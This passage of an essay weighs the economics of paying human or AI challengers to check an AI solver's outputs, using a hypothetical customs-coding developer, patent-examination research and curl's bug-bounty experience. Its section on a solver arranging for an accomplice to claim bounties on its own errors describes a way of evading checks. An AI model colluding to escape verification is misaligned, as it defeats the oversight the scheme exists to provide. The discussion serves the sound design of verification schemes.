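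The correlation may be even higher for some tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which by this formula makes the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. It cites earlier work that usually found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people. Forecasting probably exaggerates the problem, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, whereas a customs code already has a right answer.

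Blind spots also make it less effective to target checks by running several cheap AI challengers and investigating where they disagree. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) modelled workers who vote on each case, with a 10% chance that a case triggers a failure they all share. When the shared failure made each worker wrong 80% of the time, checking the closest votes reduced the overall error rate from 11.6% to 7.9%, while the same number of random checks reduced it to 9.1%. When the shared failure made each worker wrong 90% of the time, the error rate was 10.0% after checking the closest votes and 9.4% after random checks, because the workers were often unanimously wrong and checking close votes missed those errors.

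The value of checking also depends on the final checker's blind spots. In the same model, when the final checker always failed on the cases that triggered the shared failure, checking every case produced an error rate of 11.8%, slightly higher than the rate with no checks.

Challengers are more useful when they differ from the solver. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured how much more accurate a solver would become if it kept trying until a checker accepted its answer. Checkers from a different model family brought the largest improvement, and models checking themselves brought the smallest. Models that were better at solving problems were also better at checking other families' answers, but not their own.

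A different challenger must still be capable enough to find the errors. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker checker, could not identify errors in the work of stronger models such as GPT-5 on difficult mathematics problems.

A developer with several capable challengers should rotate them through every category. Suppose there are five, and each misses every error in half of the categories, independently of the others. If one challenger makes all five checks in a category, half of the categories get no useful check. That share falls to about 3% if each challenger makes one of the five checks, on different outputs, though it would be higher if the challengers tend to miss errors in the same categories. The average is 2.5 useful checks per category either way, so the developer would still have to double the floor to restore the intended rate.

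Asking a more specific question may help even without a different model. Jin and colleagues turned each doubtful answer into a small factual test and had the model record what the image showed without seeing the competing answers. This caught 24% of the wrong answers the model had accepted, but it also overturned 12% of the right ones. A customs challenger could look up a violin's age in the documents before considering whether its customs code is right. If customs checks raised as many false alarms, someone would still have to confirm each objection before it led to a penalty.

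## What subsidised checking costs and when it is not worth it

With a 5% floor, the customs developer sends challengers 2,500 items a month at about $6.90 each, so the first month costs $17,250. This assumes that 2% of the items contain planted errors. Challengers collect $5,000 for the 50 planted errors and $12,250 for the roughly 122 real errors they find in the other 2,450 items. As the solver becomes more careful, payments for real errors shrink and the monthly cost falls toward $5,000.

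### How much harm an error has to do

If the only benefit is correcting those 122 errors, each one has to do about $140 of harm to justify the bill. If the penalties also prevent half of the 2,500 errors the solver makes each month, each prevented error only has to do about $14 of harm. Fewer errors also mean fewer bounties, so at an error rate of 2.5% the bill falls to $11,125, or about $9 per prevented error.

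Once natural errors are gone, the developer spends $5,000 a month checking outputs that are all correct. If stopping the checks would bring back 2,500 errors a month, the developer is paying only $2 to prevent each one. But because the checks find no errors, they look like waste, and someone will eventually propose cutting them.

Most of the first month's bill is profit for the challengers. They do $5,000 of work and receive $17,250, because there were far more real errors than they expected. A public body that didn't mind who ended up with the money would count only the $5,000 as a cost. The break-even harm for correction alone would then be about $41.

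These figures leave out the judge's time. Suppose each ruling takes an expert ten minutes at $120 an hour, which costs $20. Suppose challengers wrongly object to 1% of correct outputs, and the judge reviews a random 2% of the outputs nobody challenged.

| Monthly cost | 5% of outputs wrong | 2.5% wrong | No natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounties for planted errors | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
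| Bounties for real errors | $12,250 | $6,125 | $0 |
| Rulings on objections | $2,900 | $1,700 | $500 |
| Random review | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $40,150 | $32,825 | $25,500 |

Including the judge raises the first month's break-even harm from $14 to about $32 per prevented error. For correction alone, it rises from $140 to about $240, even after counting the roughly 48 extra errors that the random review finds.

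Random review is the obvious place to save money. Cutting it to 0.5% would save $15,000 a month, but the developer would then have to estimate the number of missed errors from only about a dozen finds. The developer shouldn't cut it to zero without adding checks elsewhere, because the remaining checks would cover only 2,450 real outputs, or 4.9% of the total, which is just short of what deterrence requires.

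The judge could do all the checking instead, but reviewing 5% of outputs would cost $50,000 every month, however accurate the solver became. Paying challengers is worthwhile only while a check costs much less than a ruling.

The budget also leaves out the cost of learning. If someone needs $100 of study before they can check antique instruments, and then checks five items a month, the study adds $1.67 to each check in the first year. Rotating five people through every category would require $250,000 of study, more than the developer would spend on the checks themselves. A floor that covers every obscure category therefore probably depends on AI challengers or on people who already know the subject.

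### The argument for leaving errors alone

Few people look at obscure outputs, possibly because they don't matter. The best-known version of this argument is Lemley's (2001) *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, which asked whether the US patent office should examine applications more carefully. Examiners spent an average of 18 hours on each one and let many bad patents through. But owners took at most about 2% of patents to court, and Lemley guessed that they litigated or licensed for royalties only about 5%. He concluded that it was cheaper to examine those few patents closely when a dispute arose, and that the office was "rationally ignorant" about the rest.

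He estimated that doubling examination time would add $1.52 billion a year to the cost of obtaining patents. If the office then issued 10% fewer patents, the country would save 10% of what it spent on litigation and licensing, or $262 million. Even if the extra examination eliminated 46% of patents, the share that courts found invalid when they ruled on validity, the saving would be only $1.21 billion.

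Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, replaced several of Lemley's guesses with estimates. Examiners get less time per application after certain promotions, so Frakes and Wasserman could compare the same examiners' decisions before and after. Using data on 3.9 million applications, they found that examiners granted more patents when they had less time, and that those patents were litigated more often.

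| Effect of doubling examination time | Lemley | Frakes and Wasserman |
|---|---|---|
| Patents issued | 10% fewer (assumed) | 27% fewer |
| Litigation costs | 10% lower (assumed) | 44% lower |
| Added cost per year | $1.52 billion | $660 million |
| Savings per year | $262 million | $904 million |

Their savings consist of $491 million in court cases, $112 million in challenges before the patent office's own tribunal, and $301 million in applicants' legal fees. Lemley assumed that closer examination would mean more work for applicants' lawyers, whereas Frakes and Wasserman estimated that it would mean fewer rounds of argument with the examiner. Without the saving in legal fees, the benefits come to $603 million, slightly less than the cost, as a review on Jotwell also points out. According to the review, the estimates also assume that what happens to examiners around a promotion would happen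 if the whole office had more time. Neither total includes the harm that bad patents do by raising prices or discouraging competitors, which would favour more examination.

Lemley's argument is strong against checking that only corrects errors. If one wrong customs code in twenty ever matters to anyone, each one that does must cause about $2,800 of harm to justify the first month's bounties. The argument is weaker if checking deters errors, because the developer then pays to check 5% of outputs and may get better work on all of them. If checking prevented half of the errors, about $280 of harm from each code that mattered would justify the same bounties.

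His alternative also depends on someone challenging the bad patents that matter. *Incentives to Challenge and Defend Patents*, a 2004 article by Joseph Farrell and Robert Merges, argues that this won't reliably happen through litigation, because a patent's owner often has much more at stake than a potential challenger (quoted in IPBiz, *Further criticism of Lemley's "rational ignorance" at the USPTO*, 2004).

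Software provides more recent evidence that obscure errors can be unimportant. In November 2026 Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks open-source programs for security flaws, sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities to the maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected the other four. He observes that AI tends to find problems no user has run into. He was willing to join the programme but may reconsider if the findings remain this trivial.

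### Rare disasters and tasks that matter later

An estimate of average harm can miss a few very harmful errors. Suppose one wrong code in 10,000 lets a dangerous chemical through without inspection and does $1 million of harm. That adds $100 to the average harm of an error, enough to justify the subsidy if it prevents half of all errors. With 2,500 errors a month, such an error would happen about once every four months, and challengers would catch one only about every seven years with a 5% floor. Nearly all of the benefit would therefore have to come from deterrence, but a penalty for carelessness may not prevent errors that solvers make because a case is hard.

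The checks won't reveal how common these disasters are either, because there is only about a 1% chance that a month's 122 errors include one. The developer has to estimate the rate from what it knows about customs work. If only one error in 100,000 caused a disaster, preventing half of the errors would save $12,500 a month, well below the $40,150 cost. If the developer can tell in advance which shipments might contain dangerous chemicals, it should check all of those rather than rely on a minimum rate of random checks.

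Some tasks become important only later. According to Written Description (2014), a blog on patent research, Edmund Kitch argued in 1966 that it might not make sense to spend more on examining patents because it is hard to predict which ones will matter. This difficulty is a reason to wait, but it also makes it hard to limit early checks to the patents that will matter.

Once a category is accurate, a customs developer can keep checking it five times a month for about $10, or $120 a year. If the developer stops checking and a new tariff then makes the category important, retraining the solver might take 400 checks, costing about $2,800. On these figures alone, this floor of five checks a month is cheaper if the category has more than about a 4% chance each year of becoming important. Counting the errors that importers suffer before anyone notices the change would lower that threshold. The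 delay may be long, judging by patents, where Lemley reports an average of 8.6 years between the issue of a litigated patent and a final decision on its validity.

Waiting makes more sense if the developer keeps the shipment documents, because challengers can then still check old codes and importers can reclaim overpaid duty.

### More reports than the judge can read

A scheme that pays for errors may attract more reports than anyone can assess. The best-documented case is curl, which launched its bug bounty in April 2019 and ended it on January 31, 2026, to reduce what Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, called "terror reporting". Reporters had been sending in large numbers of false, AI-written claims. According to LWN, a news site about free software, Stenberg first asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people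 stopped admitting it. Banning reporters didn't work well because they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

Reports kept flooding in after curl ended its bounty. Stenberg writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that they became better and more numerous after curl returned to the reporting site HackerOne in March. By April they were arriving at a little over twice the 2025 rate, according to his weekly email of April 11. In one especially bad week in October, about ten arrived each day. False reports had practically disappeared by then, he writes in *ignore the slop* (2026), although every report of the previous few months had involved AI.

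The maintainers were still overwhelmed, because accurate reports also take time to assess. From October 26 they asked people to file all but the most serious reports in public, where more volunteers could help. Stenberg (2026) calls this part of a "survival strategy" in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*.

We can't tell from curl's record whether false reports ended because the bounty did or because AI models improved during those months. The record does show that many people will check well-known software without a reward. That weakens the case for subsidising checks of well-known tasks, but provides little evidence about obscure ones.

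The computer scientist Donald Knuth has a similar problem on a smaller scale. He has long rewarded the first reader to find each error in some of his books, traditionally with $2.56 (Newsroom America, *THE CAT ANOMALY #7*, 2026). In November 2026 he stopped looking at new reports because language models let readers submit them faster than he could read them. Random sampling indicated that the vast majority of recent reports repeated errors that other readers had already submitted (Knuth, *Moratorium*, 2026).

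A subsidy that assigns items to challengers avoids much of this. Each of the 2,500 customs items goes to one challenger, so no two challengers report the same output. Unlike with an open bounty, the judge can receive at most 2,500 objections from the programme in a month. If that is too many, the developer can send out fewer items.

Charging for objections also helps, even if people can open new accounts freely. In *Who Moved the Frontier?*, Zanolini and Le (2026) study contests in which anyone can submit an improvement to a shared problem and a noisy test decides whether to accept it. On their own training runs, a test with one run per side accepted a change 8 times out of 20 when the change only renamed a variable. They prove that, under this kind of noise, any scheme that pays for real improvements and never takes money back also pays something, on average, for useless ones. They propose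 charging a fee per submission at least as large as the average amount a useless submission would earn by luck.

If the customs judge wrongly upheld 5% of baseless objections, each would earn an average of $5 from a $100 bounty, so the fee would have to be at least $5 to deter them. That would hardly deter an honest challenger with a strong case. A $10 fee would also discourage long shots, because an objection would be worth making only if the output had more than about a 5% chance of being wrong. This would probably suit an overloaded judge. But the developer would need a good estimate of the judge's error rate to set the fee, and Zanolini and Le acknowledge that nothing in their scheme enforces the corresponding limit on noise.

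### Finding errors without fixing them

Checks meant to get errors corrected are worthwhile only if someone has time to correct them. Nearly two weeks after the OSS Scanner report arrived, curl's maintainers had not dealt with 11 of the 41 problems it identified. Several findings came with a proposed patch, and some patches were almost exactly right. More often, according to Stenberg, someone had to work through an overlong report and write the fix.

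A customs developer has an easier job in one respect, because it can use a proven error as a training penalty even if nobody corrects the original code. But a single finding can create a lot of work. If challengers discover that every code in a category is wrong, the developer has to reopen 1,200 codes from the past year. At ten minutes each, that takes 200 hours of expert time and costs $24,000. A developer with no money for repairs should probably fund fewer checks and keep some of the budget for acting on the results.

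### Collecting a bounty from a friend

A solver that can arrange for an accomplice to catch its errors may escape most of the penalty. Lee (2025), in *Hollow Victory*, works this out for rollups. Suppose a dishonest solver posts a deposit D, and a successful challenger receives a share α of it. If the solver controls the winning challenger, it loses only

(1 − α) × D

A cheater who puts down a $1,000 deposit, challenges their own false result and collects a 95% reward loses only $50. Most of the rollups Lee considered paid out nearly the whole deposit. Arbitrum's documentation guaranteed only 1%, although its governing organisation could award more. A low reward makes this trick more expensive but gives honest challengers less reason to check.

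A solver without an accomplice can still recover money by auctioning the right to win the dispute, which leaves the buyer with very little. Lee proposes holding rewards in escrow and having challengers commit to their challenges before revealing them.

An AI solver's penalty is a lower training reward, which no accomplice can give back. Collusion is a greater threat to the developer's money, because an insider who plants a wrong code can split the $100 bounty with a friend who reports it. Random assignment makes this far less profitable. If the developer sends 5% of outputs to 100 challengers, the friend has a 1 in 2,000 chance of receiving any particular code, so each planted mistake earns the pair five cents on average. The insider could plant thousands of mistakes, but someone would probably notice.

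Collusion also limits how much a developer can pay explorers for leading their rivals to bad categories. If explorers get a share of later finds, and later challengers decide who deserves the credit, those challengers can name their own second accounts. Zanolini and Le prove that if a payment rule can't distinguish honest credit from fake credit, and neither rewards lying nor punishes honesty, it can pay no more for credit than lying costs. If accounts are free, that may be almost nothing. A developer can pay explorers more by verifying challengers' identities or by recording for itself who found the first error in each category.

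### Paying for checks that would have happened anyway

Subsidised checks can also drive out voluntary ones. Suppose challengers in a well-known customs category have learned the true error rate and settled at the equilibrium of the verifier's dilemma. They check 5% of outputs, 2% of outputs are wrong, and they break even. If the developer pays for random checks on another 3% of outputs, the solver faces a total rate of 8% and becomes more careful. The voluntary challengers then find fewer errors, and some leave. They keep leaving until voluntary checks cover only 2% of outputs, which returns the total rate to 5% and the error rate to 2%.

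The developer has paid for those checks without changing the error rate. To reduce that rate below 2%, it has to fund a checking rate above 5% by itself, because volunteers then have no reason to stay. It also can't easily withdraw the subsidy later, because the volunteers would return only after errors did.

This assumes that challengers know the error rate and respond only to profit, so real displacement would probably be less complete. It's still a good reason to keep the subsidy away from categories that already attract challengers. Obscure categories have no voluntary checks to displace. Stenberg's comments on OSS Scanner illustrate the difference. He thinks someone else would probably have found and reported the same flaws if curl hadn't asked for the scan, since many people have capable tools. That seems less likely for a program that almost nobody has heard of.

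### When a check costs two cents

If an AI check costs two cents and the developer runs the checkers itself, a 5% floor costs $50 a month plus the judge's time. The developer might then prefer to check everything, which would cost $1,000. But if the checkers caught every error and wrongly flagged 1% of right answers, they would raise 2,975 objections in the first month. Rulings at $20 each would cost $59,500, almost sixty times as much as the checks.

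Even so, each corrected error costs only about $24 in total, compared with $140 or more under the human floor. If a $2 human check is enough to confirm each objection, the cost falls below $3. Correcting even fairly trivial errors might then be worthwhile, and Lemley's argument would be much weaker. Deterrence alone still doesn't require checking everything, so a developer who cares mainly about deterrence can keep a small floor and save the judge's time.

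These are best-case figures, since they assume that the checkers have no blind spots. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) measured how much human review was still needed to leave no more than 1% of the output wrong when AI models did six kinds of document work common in financial services. When the models gave no indication of their confidence, people had to review everything because they couldn't tell what to skip. Requiring the models to cite sources and state their confidence reduced the share needing review to 49%. Having them also check their own work reduced it to 44%, but took 2.3 times as long as the plain version and didn't make the answers more accurate.

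Having people review 49% of the customs codes would cost about $49,000 a month, half the price of checking them all. The study was small, with four models, and used fairly simple methods for finding errors. But the task closest to customs work, sorting clients into regulatory categories, was among the harder ones. The models got about 89% of it right, compared with 100% when they copied fixed details from a document.

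It also showed that cheaper models may not remove the cost of establishing the right answer. One of Ahuja's answer keys was wrong. Two models lost marks for correct answers, and a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key. Every automatic safeguard passed, and Ahuja found the problem only because a result looked implausible. If the developer in a paid-challenge scheme was wrong about a planted error, the scheme would similarly penalise careful challengers and reward those who shared the misunderstanding. An expert in antique instruments still has to settle such cases.

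### Refusing the task, asking for proof, or accepting errors

A developer who doesn't want to pay for checks could stop offering the obscure tasks. Suppose a correct code is worth $5 to an importer, and checking halves the error rate but costs the full first-month amount, about 80 cents per output. If we ignore the few errors that the checks correct directly, the best choice depends on how much harm a wrong code does.

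| Harm from one wrong code | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Less than about $27 | Accept the errors |
| About $27 to $163 | Fund the checks |
| More than about $163 | Refuse the task |

Subsidised checking is worth it only in the middle of the range. That middle part widens at both ends if the subsidy costs less, and narrows if checking deters fewer errors. If the subsidy prevented only a tenth of the errors, it would never be the best choice at this price.

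Refusing a whole category also discards the correct answers in it. A solver that declines only the cases it is likely to get wrong is much more useful, and Agarwal and colleagues trained one to do this fairly well on programming tasks. The developer also needs evidence about which categories to refuse, and for an obscure category that evidence usually has to come from funded checks. Checking a one-off sample of 59 outputs costs about $400 and has a 95% chance of revealing at least one error if 5% of the category's outputs are wrong.

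Another option is to accept only answers that come with a proof. Zanolini and Le describe a public contest in which every submission has to pass a mathematical proof checker. When a task allows this, there is little reason to pay challengers to look for errors. Customs codes can't be proved this way, but the developer could require the solver to quote the documents and tariff rules it relied on, and a simple program could confirm that the quotations are real.

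Asking for evidence can be expensive when people have to supply it. Lemley considered making every patent applicant search for earlier inventions, which would have added $8,000 to $10,000 to most applications, and rejected the idea for the same reason he rejected longer examinations. AI can supply evidence with much less effort. In Ahuja's tests, citing sources and stating confidence increased the average response time from 9.7 to 11.9 seconds. About 7% of the quoted passages didn't appear in the source documents, but a program can detect these. A real quotation can still fail to support the answer, so the developer would need some challengers, but each check should take them less time.

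A developer that accepts errors can still spend the money on the answers people dispute, as Lemley wanted to do with patents. The $17,250 that the customs developer would spend on bounties in the first month would pay for about 860 rulings on codes that importers have disputed. This is sensible if the people an error harms can recognise it. But an importer who has paid too little duty has no reason to complain, and one who has paid too much may never find out that another code would have been cheaper.
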